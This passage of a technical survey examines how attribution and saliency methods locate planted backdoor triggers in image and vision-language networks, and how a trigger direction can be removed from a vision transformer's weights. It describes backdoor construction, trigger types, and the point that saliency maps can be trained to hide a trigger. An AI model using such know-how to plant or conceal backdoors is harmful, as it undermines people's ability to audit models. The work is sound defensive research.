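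For occlusion and LIME, the corresponding choice is what replaces the missing part. Delaunay compared deleting words from a text with replacing them by a mask marker. On one task, removing the top-ranked words lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.66 on average with deletion and 0.60 with the marker. Delaunay attributes the difference to the marker being unfamiliar to the model.

Maps also differ in whether they show signed or absolute scores. The sign of an input gradient only indicates whether brightening a pixel would raise the logit. It can be negative all over a dark sticker that strongly supports the target, which is a reason to drop the sign. With integrated gradients or Shapley values, the sign is worth keeping because it shows whether a feature supports or opposes the target. If g = 6t − 2h, the host opposes the target, but absolute scores of 6 and 2 would make it look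 like weak support. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) tested both options on image classifiers with known triggers. Absolute values consistently helped the plain gradient methods, made little difference to Grad-CAM, and mattered less for integrated gradients on darker images, which are closer to the black baseline.

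The next choice is whether to attribute the logit or the probability. Delaunay gives an example in which removing one of two redundant clues lowers the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Probabilities can also create interactions that the logits don't have. For the sum 2t + 2h, with a single rival class whose logit is 0, the probability of the target is 0.50 with neither part, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both. The interaction is therefore −0.28, so an additive network would appear to contain redundancy. In Yang and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients did better on logits and Grad-CAM on probabilities, and the gap shrank as the number of classes grew.

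Finally, the credit a signal receives can depend on which class is explained. If the signal flips a decision only by lowering the logit of the host's true class, an attribution of the target logit gives the signal no credit. The difference between the two logits is safer to explain because its sign determines which of the two classes scores higher. Yang and colleagues tried a related contrastive output, which compares a class with its alternatives. It worked about as well as the usual output with integrated gradients but less well with plain gradients.

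### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The sum and the product are one pair of networks that an attribution can't separate. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such pairs exist for almost any question about how a network behaves near a given input. These questions concern what happens to the output when one feature moves by at most δ from its current value, for example whether the output changes at all, or whether it rises or falls.

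Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, the score of each feature depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature varies continuously, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.
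- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models with the local behavior of interest that are piecewise linear everywhere else. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Then for any local behavior and any number φ, some model in the class behaves in exactly that way near the input and has an attribution of φ. It follows that any test that uses only the attribution satisfies

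specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rate at which the test detects the behavior when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports the alternative. Each is the rate for the worst model in the class. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

A complete attribution method can give a signal a high score when small changes in the signal's strength don't affect the logit, and a score of zero when they affect it strongly. If the logit is g = 4 min(1, 2t), where t is the signal's strength, any complete method gives the signal a score of 4, but the logit is constant near t = 1. If g = 4t(t − 1), the logit is 0 at both t = 0 and t = 1, so the score is 0, but the slope at t = 1 is 4.

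A saliency map may still be able to find a sticker, because the theorem is about the worst model in a very large class, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on eight datasets, with ten networks for each, and integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing in nearly all of the experiments. On images, plain gradients and LIME did no better. However, these experiments changed one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range, which is very different from pasting or removing a whole pattern.

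The usual question about an overlaid signal is also different, because it concerns removing the signal entirely, from t = 1 to t = 0. If the baseline is the input without the signal, it lies inside that range, and the theorem's first condition fails. The theorem doesn't cover the presence or absence of a single word in a text either, because its proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values. In these cases, as with the sum and the product, a score that divides up the interaction does not show the effect of removal.

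Bilodeau and colleagues also prove two positive results. For small enough changes, the plain gradient always gives the right answer about whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided that the gradient exists. Its score of zero for the saturated signal is therefore correct as an answer to the local question. And anyone who can run the network many times can simply vary the feature and look. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, then n random trials within a range δ detect an effect of size ε with a sensitivity of at least

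1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. For a watermark of ten pixels, with L = 1, changes of 5% and effects above 1%, they calculate that about 20,000 trials give a sensitivity above 90%. Most of that cost comes from varying ten pixels independently. If the pattern is known, its overall strength is a single feature, and under the same limit on steepness the formula gives 92% after five trials. Knowing the signal makes direct experiments cheap enough that an attribution is often unnecessary.

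*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. Signal and host evidence can be correlated by design, as in Barni and colleagues' experiment, where every training digit with the ramp was a genuine 4. Two equally accurate networks trained on such data might rely on ramp and shape to different degrees, and the same ranking would then be wrong about at least one of them. This is a good reason not to apply one backdoored model's attribution map to another, but it doesn't prevent us from explaining a single network.

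### Scoring interactions directly

If the trouble is that single-feature scores absorb the interaction, an obvious reply is to give the interaction a score of its own. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) motivates this with negation, where a word such as "not" has its effect through the words around it. The Shapley interaction index for parts i and j is a weighted average, over all subsets T of the remaining parts, of

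g(T ∪ {i, j}) − g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T ∪ {j}) + g(T)

With only signal and host, the index is their plain interaction, which is 0 for the sum and 4 for the product. With more parts, it averages the interaction over many backgrounds made from pieces of the input, which removes the need to pick one background. However, opposite effects can cancel in the average, so a signal that reinforces a host feature in some contexts and suppresses it in others could score zero.

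Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, developed Integrated Hessians by applying integrated gradients twice. The integrated gradient of the signal is itself a function of the whole input, so one can ask how much of it is due to the host:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²g(b + αβ(x − b))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

For the sum, the second derivative is zero, so Integrated Hessians assign 2 each to the signal and the host as their own effects and nothing to the pair. For the product, the second derivative is 4 and αβ averages 1/4, so Γ is 1 for signal with host and 1 for host with signal. The signal and the host are also assigned 1 each as their own effects, although neither does anything alone. The method therefore detects the interaction but assigns only half of it to the pair, because the scores have to add up to 4.

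The method also needs a change before it works on most networks. Networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and every interaction would come out as zero. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, without retraining. The explanation then applies to a slightly different network, and it is unclear how much this matters for a sharp trigger threshold. The method is fast, however. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, while Integrated Hessians remained practical at that size.

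Cost is the main obstacle for interaction scores in general. A picture cut into 256 tiles has 32,640 pairs of tiles and about 2.8 million triples. According to Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20 features. SPEX reaches about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It writes the output as a sum over groups of features,

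g(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

where S is the set of visible features and F(T) is the coefficient of group T. For the product, F is −1 for the signal, −1 for the host and 1 for the pair. For the sum it is −1, −1 and 0. The single-feature coefficients are identical, and only the pair's coefficient separates the two functions. To find the few large coefficients without trying every group, SPEX chooses its masks according to an error-correcting code, so that the pattern of changes in the output identifies the responsible group in much the same way that a receiver locates errors in a noisy message.

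One of the SPEX case studies resembles an overlaid signal. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a trolley problem changed so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. Asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the familiar words of the original puzzle drove the answer in combination.

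SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs roughly a tenth as many. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains decision trees to imitate the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. It also assumes that when several features have a large interaction, smaller groups of those features have large coefficients too. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, this held for more than 80% of the relevant subgroups.

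It also holds for the product, whose single-feature coefficients are as large as the pair's. It would fail for a trigger that swaps two classes. Such a trigger raises the target logit on one kind of host and lowers it equally on the other, so the pair has a large coefficient and the single features have coefficients of zero. Trees that add one feature at a time could easily miss it.

Another weakness is that ProxySPEX computes the trees' interactions, which may not match the network's. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) add a correction estimated from the trees' errors. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and can handle thousands of features. But the correction gets noisier as the number of features grows. For interactions among k of n features, the bound on its variance grows as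 nᵏ⁻¹, and they recommend using the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

Much of this machinery is unnecessary when the signal is already known. The four runs described in the previous section give the signal's interaction with the host as a whole. To find which parts of the host it interacts with, an experimenter can cover each of 256 tiles in turn, once with the signal present and once with it absent, which takes 514 runs including the two uncovered images. This measures each tile's interaction with the signal only while the rest of the picture is in place, so it would miss groups of tiles that can replace one another. The scalable methods are most valuable for finding such groups or a signal that nobody has identified.

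There is little evidence on triggers. The main experiments on SPEX and ProxySPEX use film reviews, question answering and captioned images, where nobody planted a known interaction to check the results against. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) criticizes SPEX for being tested on few datasets, and notes that the human annotations used to check it are lists that don't show how items combine.

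Delaunay comes closer, with rules based on code words. The prompt instructed a model to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if certain words appeared in it, such as "velvet" and "cobalt". Some rules required both words and others required only one. Shapley values split the credit equally between the two words under each kind of rule, as they would between t and h for 4·t·h and 4 max(t, h). Pairwise interaction scores are positive when a rule requires both words and negative when either word is enough. For the "either" rules, scores computed from log-odds recovered the rule in 89% to 100% of cases, compared with only 57% to 82% for scores computed from probabilities. For the "both" rules, the two did about equally well. This is encouraging, but the rule was written in the prompt, not trained into the network, and the interaction was between two parts of the trigger. Delaunay did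 not test whether the scores would do as well for a trained trigger and its host.

For signals not seen in training, *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) measured interactions between pairs of image regions before and after an adversarial perturbation. The interactions changed little when few other regions were visible, but when 95% of the image was visible, the average interaction in one standard network fell from 0.01 to −0.059. The perturbation apparently disrupts how regions of the host combine to affect the network's output when most of the image is visible, an effect that scores for individual regions could not express.

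## What happened when saliency methods were tested on known triggers

Researchers have used planted triggers, whose locations are known, to test whether attribution methods misjudge overlaid signals in trained networks. A saliency map is normally hard to check because nobody knows which parts of a photograph the network relied on. But an image with a sticker is identical to its host everywhere outside the mask M. If the network classifies the host correctly but gives the target class once the sticker is added, something inside M changed the decision, and a map that shows nothing there has missed it.

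In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) describe a network that classified any picture with a yellow square in the corner as a tench, a kind of fish. When they put the square on a photograph of a harvester, the network classified it as a tench, but the saliency map highlighted the hay instead of the square.

Older tests removed the pixels that a saliency method highlighted and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. The resulting images look unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Retraining the network on the altered images avoids this problem but takes a lot of computation. With a known trigger, the experimenter has the original picture and can restore its pixels.

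### Overlap and recovery

Lin and colleagues planted triggers in 36 neural networks built on three convolutional designs from 2012 to 2015 (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50). The networks sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Half of them had a single trigger, a gray square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom right corner or at random. The other half had eight triggers each, which differed in texture, color or shape, each with its own target class.

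The researchers tested seven methods on 100 images. Four use gradients: the input gradient, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation (which discards negative values while computing the gradient) and guided Grad-CAM (which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps). The other three change the input and observe the output: occlusion with a sliding window, feature ablation (which covers preset blocks of pixels) and LIME.

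For each map, an edge-finding program drew a box B′ around the most salient region. The first score compares this box with the box B around the real trigger:

overlap = area(B ∩ B′) / area(B ∪ B′)

For the second score, the recovery rate, the researchers replaced everything inside B′ with the original pixels and measured the share of images that the network then assigned to their true class.

The two scores can give the same method opposite rankings. On ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had the lowest overlap of the seven methods (0.16) but the highest recovery rate (100%).

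| Network and trigger (20 pixels wide) | Method | Overlap | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, gray square in corner | Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 100% |
| ResNet-50, gray square in corner | Guided Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 82% |
| AlexNet, textured squares in corner | Grad-CAM | 0.45 | 18% |
| AlexNet, various shapes at random places | LIME | 0.13 | 97% |

Grad-CAM's coarse grid explains the first row. On ResNet-50, its box was much too large but contained the whole trigger. A 20-by-20-pixel trigger covers 400 pixels, so a 2,500-pixel box around it has an overlap of 400/2,500, or 0.16. A 64-pixel box inside the trigger would also have an overlap of 0.16, but restoring it would leave 84% of the trigger in place. On AlexNet and VGG16, Lin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM tended to highlight only a small region inside the trigger. This explains how it could have almost three times the overlap in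 the third row and still rarely recover the true class.

Recovery is closer to what an explanation should provide, because it tests whether the highlighted region contains what changed the decision, but it is far too lenient on its own. A box around the entire picture would restore the original and score perfectly on every image the network classifies correctly. The box would also score perfectly on Lin and colleagues' third measure, the normalized number of pixels that still differ from the original after the repair. Only the overlap measure penalizes a map for highlighting too much.

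Lin and colleagues concluded that only LIME could uncover the entire trigger. It had the best recovery rate on 14 of the 18 networks with several triggers and on 8 of the 18 with one. But the average overlap between its box and the trigger ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, depending on the network. They report that the box often matched the trigger exactly. If so, it must have been far off on many other images.

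Occlusion shows a more regular weakness. This table gives its recovery rate for triggers at random places.

| Network | 20 pixels wide | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 68% | 45% | 9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 32% | 15% |
| AlexNet | 78% | 62% | 55% |

According to Lin and colleagues, occlusion has trouble with random positions because its window moves in fixed steps that may not line up with the trigger. That doesn't explain why larger triggers are harder. One possible reason is that the part of a large trigger the window leaves visible is enough to keep the network's answer the same. But the plain gradient's recovery rate rose with trigger size on ResNet-50 (from 45% to 71%) and AlexNet (from 88% to 98%), so larger triggers are not harder for every method.

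The methods that change the input also took longer. Feature ablation, the slowest, needed more than 75 seconds for one map on VGG16.

### How the scoring affects the ranking

*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies three faults in how Lin and colleagues scored saliency methods. They took absolute values for some gradient methods but not others. They used one fixed threshold to decide which pixels counted as salient, although the same threshold selects a very different share of the pixels in different maps. They also compared boxes around the salient pixels instead of the pixels themselves, which distorts the result if the trigger has a complicated shape.

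Ya and colleagues took absolute values throughout. They selected the M highest-scoring pixels, where M is the number of pixels in the trigger, and compared them directly with the trigger. The next table shows the overlap under both scoring rules for a network that classifies small photographs and whose trigger is a square in the corner of the image.

| Method | Original scoring | Corrected scoring |
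|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.002 | 0.979 |
| Occlusion | 0.437 | 0.885 |
| Feature ablation | 0.543 | 0.494 |
| Input gradient | 0.306 | 0.212 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.011 | 0.000 |

LIME moves from last place to first, although neither the network nor the method has changed. The fixed threshold was the most damaging of the three faults. Much of what seemed to be a finding about saliency methods therefore came from how the researchers turned a map into a region.

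The corrected rule is also biased, because it supplies every method with the trigger's size. Someone examining an unfamiliar network wouldn't know whether to trust the top nine pixels of a map or the top nine hundred. The rule makes Grad-CAM very unlikely to succeed on a tiny trigger. Its map varies smoothly from one coarse cell to the next, so its few highest pixels can easily miss the trigger even if the right general area is bright. Grad-CAM got a perfect score for finding such an area in Lin and colleagues' recovery test on ResNet-50.

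In the corrected results, the input gradient and guided backpropagation have identical scores, to three decimals, in all eight combinations of dataset and trigger. The two methods should normally produce different maps. The most likely explanation is that guided backpropagation wasn't working, so its scores are best ignored.

### Comparison with an edge detector

A saliency map could highlight a bright sticker just because the sticker stands out. Earlier work cited by Lin and colleagues found that some methods produce similar maps for a normal network and for one trained on randomized labels. This suggests that such maps depend more on the picture than on what the network has learned. An edge detector is therefore a useful baseline, because it marks sharp changes in brightness without any access to the network.

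Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used this baseline in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They had planted 12 triggers in one ResNet-50 network, mainly to test methods that try to synthesize an unknown trigger.

| Kind of trigger | Examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (4) | smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole image (4) | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
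| Object that occurs naturally in the image (4) | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31% to 43% |

The saliency experiment used only patches as triggers. Each patch was 64 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, with blurred edges so that the network couldn't just learn to detect a sharp border. Casper and colleagues ran 16 methods on 100 images containing a patch and scored each saliency map by its Pearson correlation with the patch's mask. They repeated the test on a second network, VGG19.

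Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others beat it on average, but only modestly: the input gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and a sampled version of Shapley values. According to the paper's main text, most of the tools "struggle to beat" the baseline, which is a fair summary of the ten that didn't beat it on average but leaves out a clear pattern. Five of the six methods that change the input beat the edge detector on average, compared with only one of the ten gradient methods.

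A map that correlates poorly with the mask might still help someone find the cause of an error. The patch covers about 8% of the image. A map that highlighted one quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of 0.48, and a map that highlighted a single pixel inside it would have a correlation of 0.015. Either could be enough to draw a person's attention to the patch. Comparing the maps with the edge detector is more informative, since both are scored in the same way.

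Two of the four patches raise a further problem because they work only on images of one class. The green star turns wallets into orangutans, and the strawberry turns red wolves into geese. In training, the researchers also put these patches on images of other classes and left the labels correct, so the network had to learn a rule that involves both the star and the wallet. When the star is on a wallet, a correct map of the score for "orangutan" should therefore assign some importance to the wallet, but the mask marks only the star. If the test images included such cases, correctly highlighting the wallet would have lowered a method's correlation with the mask.

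Casper and colleagues also point out that the experiment gives saliency methods an advantage, since the methods receive images that already contain the trigger. A person who has such images can learn a lot by looking at which ones the network gets wrong.

### Faint and invisible triggers

The tests described so far all used stickers as triggers. BackX, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, includes two less obvious triggers. One is a watermark blended into the image at different levels of visibility, and the other is an invisible pattern that a separate network computes for each image. Overlap scores are meaningless for a signal that covers the whole image, and BackX scores saliency maps mainly by what happens to the model's output.

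They rank the pixels by attribution and replace the top k percent with the original ones:

x̂ = (1 − S)x′ + Sx

Here S is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 elsewhere, x′ is the marked image and x is its host. They measure how often the repaired image x̂ still gets the target class. They also measure how far each of the two competing logits has returned to its old value. With g for the logit of the target class and q for that of the true class, the two fractions are

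target remaining = [g(x̂) − g(x)] / [g(x′) − g(x)]

true class regained = [q(x̂) − q(x′)] / [q(x) − q(x′)]

With a perfect map, the repair would leave 0 of the target logit's increase and restore all of the true class's loss, a fraction of 1. Suppose the trigger raises the target logit from 2 to 12 and lowers the true class from 11 to 3. If the repair brings the target down to 4 and the true class up to 6, then 0.2 of the target's increase remains and the true class has regained 0.375 of its loss. The network now gives the correct answer, so this would count as a complete repair in a success rate, even though the true class has regained less than half of what it lost.

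Yang and colleagues found that the maps from all nine of their methods were better at identifying pixels that lowered the target class than pixels that restored the true one. This is not very surprising, because the maps explained only the target logit, and the trigger may suppress the true class through partly different pixels.

Their other main finding is that more visible triggers were not easier to locate. Trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels among the top-ranked ones, didn't improve as they made the watermark clearer. The share of marked images in training also made little difference.

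The network's response can't explain this, since it was nearly the same at every level of visibility. On small photographs, the watermark produced the target class 99.3% of the time at a visibility of 0.1 and 100% at 0.5 and above. Yang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that a network can learn a clear trigger without adjusting its weights much, so less of its sensitivity is concentrated on the trigger. Saturation is another possible explanation for gradient-based methods, since a clear watermark may be much stronger than it needs to be to produce the target class. Either way, how easily a person can see a signal is a poor guide to how well these methods will find it.

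The results for the invisible trigger should be read with more caution. Yang and colleagues left out ImageNet, the largest dataset, because restoring randomly chosen pixels was enough to disable the trigger there. On the two smaller datasets, the best gradient-based methods did very well, but Grad-CAM was competitive with them even though it can't resolve single pixels. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the trigger was weak. Methods can easily do well on a weak trigger because almost any repair disables it.

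For the watermark, methods that produce pixel-level maps generally beat Grad-CAM and similar methods. Plain gradient methods did best on small photographs, while methods related to integrated gradients did best on traffic signs and were more consistent across datasets. These results look more favorable to gradient methods than those of Casper and colleagues, but the comparison is incomplete because Yang and colleagues excluded occlusion, LIME and similar methods as unreliable and slow. Those methods did best in the other three studies, at least on small patches.

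Occlusion and feature ablation may have done well in these tests because they cover square blocks, and most of the triggers were squares or other compact shapes. Lin and colleagues' results for large triggers at random places show how much worse occlusion can do when the blocks don't suit the trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to do poorly on very small features, large features and sets of features. A faint wave across the image is a large feature, and no block can remove it without also removing the host image. None of the four studies tested a wave like the one Barni and colleagues used. All four tested only convolutional networks, so their rankings may not hold for image transformers.

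### Is the planted region the true cause?

All of these scores rest on the assumption that the network uses the trigger as the experimenter drew it. In a conference version of *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) note that a network may not rely on the whole trigger, which is their stated reason for measuring recovery as well as overlap. Ya and colleagues raise this as a general objection. If a network has learned to respond to one corner of a square, a map that highlights only that corner is correct, but its overlap with the square will be low.

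Ya and colleagues also show that backdoored networks respond to patterns that nobody planted. They ran an optimization program 1,000 times from random starting points to find patterns that make a given network choose the target class. Many of these patterns were far from the original trigger in position and worked better than it did, as measured by the network's loss. When they used three such patterns per dataset as triggers and scored the maps against them, the results changed a great deal. On small photographs, LIME's overlap fell from at least 0.96 with all four planted triggers to 0.20, 0.31 and 0.07 with the three new patterns.

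The first of these two objections is more serious. If the network uses only part of the trigger, the answer key is wrong for the image being explained. The answer key may still be right if the network would also respond to a different pattern elsewhere, because that pattern isn't in this image. The drop in LIME's score shows that success on a planted square may not carry over to other triggers, but the new patterns may just be harder to outline.

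Despite both objections, the mask still limits where the change in decision could have come from, because the marked image and its host differ only there. A map that highlights only the hay therefore fails to explain why the answer changed from "harvester" to "tench". If a map highlights part of the sticker, its overlap with the mask isn't enough to determine whether the map is right.

The mask is a weaker standard for judging a map of the target logit, because that logit may also depend on the host. In the previous section's example, where the logit is the product 4th, the host and the signal deserve equal credit, so an overlap score would count half of a correct map as an error. The mask is a fairer standard when the signal overrides its host, as many planted triggers seem to do.

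To fix this, Ya and colleagues train a network to respond to the planted trigger and to as little else as possible. In each round of training, a search program first looks for the most effective alternative pattern that shares only a limited part of its area with the real trigger. The network then learns to give the correct label for images containing that pattern, while it continues to train on ordinary images and the real trigger.

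To check the result, they used three programs to search the trained networks for alternative patterns. The table gives the share of effective patterns that were close to the real trigger, a white square three pixels wide.

| | Small photographs, before | Small photographs, after | Traffic signs, before | Traffic signs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search program | 42% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
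| Second | 19% | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Third | 10% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on unmarked images | 91.7% | 78.3% | 97.6% | 93.9% |
| Attack success rate | 97.4% | 93.7% | 94.5% | 90.2% |

The repair mostly works on small photographs. On traffic signs there was less to repair, since most of the patterns were already close to the trigger, though the standard for "close" was looser there, an overlap of 0.18 instead of 0.3. The objection is therefore stronger for some networks than for others, and it doesn't justify dismissing every test with planted triggers.

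The repair also discourages the network from responding to a small enough fragment of the real trigger, because the training counts that fragment as an alternative pattern. The network could still rely on a fragment larger than the permitted overlap. Even a successful search covers only the patterns that the program finds.

This training lowers accuracy on small photographs by 13 percentage points. Ya and colleagues consider this harmless because nobody would use such a network in practice. With a trigger five pixels wide instead of three, accuracy was 87.8%, so much of the loss can be avoided. But the networks people want to explain haven't been trained this way. A method that does well on a network with an unusually exact trigger may do worse on an ordinary one, which might respond to part of the trigger or to something vaguely like it.

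Repairing the networks also changed the conclusions very little, far less than correcting the scoring had. On the repaired networks, LIME came first, occlusion second and feature ablation third, for both small photographs and traffic signs. The ordinary networks had produced the same top three, in the same order, with the corrected scoring.

A more direct approach would be to find out which parts of the trigger each network uses before scoring any maps. Since the experimenter has both versions of the image, they can replace different combinations of trigger pixels with the originals to see which trigger pixels are needed for the target class and which are enough to produce it. If one corner alone is enough, maps should be scored against that corner. If any half of the square is enough, there is no single correct region, and a map can only be judged by whether restoring the original pixels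 where it highlights brings back the true class. This takes many runs of the network, but it is feasible for a nine-pixel trigger, which has only 512 combinations.

### Triggers in text

In text, a trigger can be a single word, which leaves less doubt about its boundaries. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) modified Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, so that it refused to answer whenever the question contained the trigger word "image" or "images". Attribution ranked the trigger word first in 499 of 500 questions.

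The attribution scores show how much each word contributed to the score of a detector the researchers had built, not to the refusal itself. The detector compares the activations of neighboring layers and raises an alert when the pattern differs from that of ordinary questions. Removing the top-ranked word cleared the alert in 491 of the 500 cases, which is good evidence that the word caused it. In a second model, BLIP, the trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks like an "o". Attribution picked out the word containing it in 1,410 of 1,500 cases, and removing or correcting that word cleared the alert in 1,318.

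The trigger was also unusually simple. Briglia and colleagues wrote code that adds a fixed vector to the model's activations whenever the trigger is present, rather than training the models to respond to it. A trained model might spread its response over several words, react to similar words or depend on the rest of the sentence. With the coded trigger, one token switches on the same addition in every host, so an attribution method has exactly one right answer to find. The result shows that attribution can work very well under these conditions, but not how often a learned trigger meets them.

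*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. Integrated gradients spread over the words around and beyond the length limit, whereas they had concentrated on the token "cf" when that was inserted as the trigger.

All of these experiments also assumed that nobody had tampered with the maps. But people can train a network so that its saliency maps highlight irrelevant regions. A harmless-looking map of an untrusted network is therefore weak evidence that the network has no trigger.

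## What happens inside image networks

A saliency map can locate a signal in the picture, but to explain the changed decision, researchers have to follow the signal through the network's layers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin and colleagues, March 2026) does this for publicly available backdoored networks of one standard design, which has 12 layers and divides each image into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. The networks classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet collections.

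Three of the seven triggers are fixed patterns: the patch from *BadNets*, another patch called TrojanNN, and a Hello Kitty picture blended into the image. The other four depend on the image they are added to: a warp and a per-image pattern, both designed by Nguyen and Tran, an invisible perturbation that a separate network computes for each image (SSBA), and a reduction in the number of color levels (BPP).

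### A direction for the trigger

In each layer, Karayalçin and colleagues take the trigger's average effect on the activations as its direction:

r = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(x′ᵢ) − a(xᵢ)]

Here a(x) is the layer's activation for image x, xᵢ is a host and x′ᵢ is the same host with the trigger. If the trigger changes one host's activation by (3, 1) and another's by (3, −1), then the average change r is (3, 0). The changes in the second number could come from an interaction between the trigger and the host, but averaging removes them from r.

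They computed r in two versions. One uses only the summary token, an extra token that the network uses for its final classification. The other joins the vectors of all tokens end to end, so it also includes information about where in the picture the trigger has its effects.

They tested the direction by steering one layer at a time, adding r to unmarked images and subtracting it from marked ones. The table gives averages over the 33 networks whose trigger worked at least 90% of the time. For each network, it uses the layer where the two scores together rose most from the previous layer.

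| Version of the direction | Unmarked images that got the target class | Marked images that regained their label |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token only | 67.6% | 21.3% |
| All tokens | 93.7% | 53.8% |

Subtracting probably works less well because the trigger moves different hosts by different amounts. If it moves one host 3 units along the direction and another 7, subtracting the average of 5 overshoots by 2 units on the first host and leaves 2 units on the second. When only the summary token is changed, later layers can also bring the trigger's signal back from the other tokens. Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the steering strength, so better results may be possible.

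### Removing the direction from the weights

Their second test changes the network permanently. Let W be a matrix whose output a component adds to the residual stream, and let r̂ be the direction scaled to length one. The edited matrix is

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

The product r̂ᵀW measures how far each column of W points along r̂, and r̂ r̂ᵀW contains the part of each column that lies along r̂. In a two-dimensional example, r̂ could be (0.6, 0.8) and W could have the columns (2, 1) and (−1, 2).

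| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Amount along r̂ | 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2 | 0.6·(−1) + 0.8·2 = 1 |
| Part to remove | 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) | 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8) |
| Edited | (0.8, −0.6) | (−1.6, 1.2) |

Both edited columns are at right angles to r̂, since 0.6·0.8 − 0.8·0.6 = 0 and −0.6·1.6 + 0.8·1.2 = 0. The edited matrix's output therefore has no component along r̂ for any input. The vector must be scaled to length one, because with the unscaled vector (3, 4) the formula would turn the first column into (−28, −39).

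Karayalçin and colleagues edited the layer that turns tiles into vectors and the output matrices of every attention and feed-forward block. The edit removes however much of the direction these matrices would have added, whereas steering subtracts the same amount from every image.

| Photographs | Networks | Attack success before | After | Marked images that regained their label | Clean accuracy before | After |
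|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 84.6% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 51.4% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 56.4% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 64.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

The one exception is the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, which still succeeded 53.9% of the time in one of the edited networks. Every other trigger's success rate fell below 5%, so the blended one accounts for most of the remaining 6.7%. The trigger's form can't be the whole reason, because the edit worked on the blended trigger on CIFAR-10. But it may contribute, since a cartoon spread over the whole picture might need more than one direction when its ear and its bow activate different features in different tiles.

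Across all 33 networks, 64.7% of marked images regained their label, compared with 82.0% accuracy on unmarked ones. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to the trigger's damage to the picture. The edit may also weaken useful features, because a transformer can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, so feature directions overlap and removing one can weaken others.

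### How the trigger reaches the summary token

Steering at each layer in turn shows roughly where the trigger takes effect. In the early layers, changing the summary token does almost nothing. Then, within two or three layers, adding the direction to that token alone becomes enough to produce the target class. For the invisible SSBA perturbation, this change begins around layer 5 or 6 on all three photo datasets. The warp and the color reduction also reach the summary token fairly early, while the two patches and the blended cartoon reach it later.

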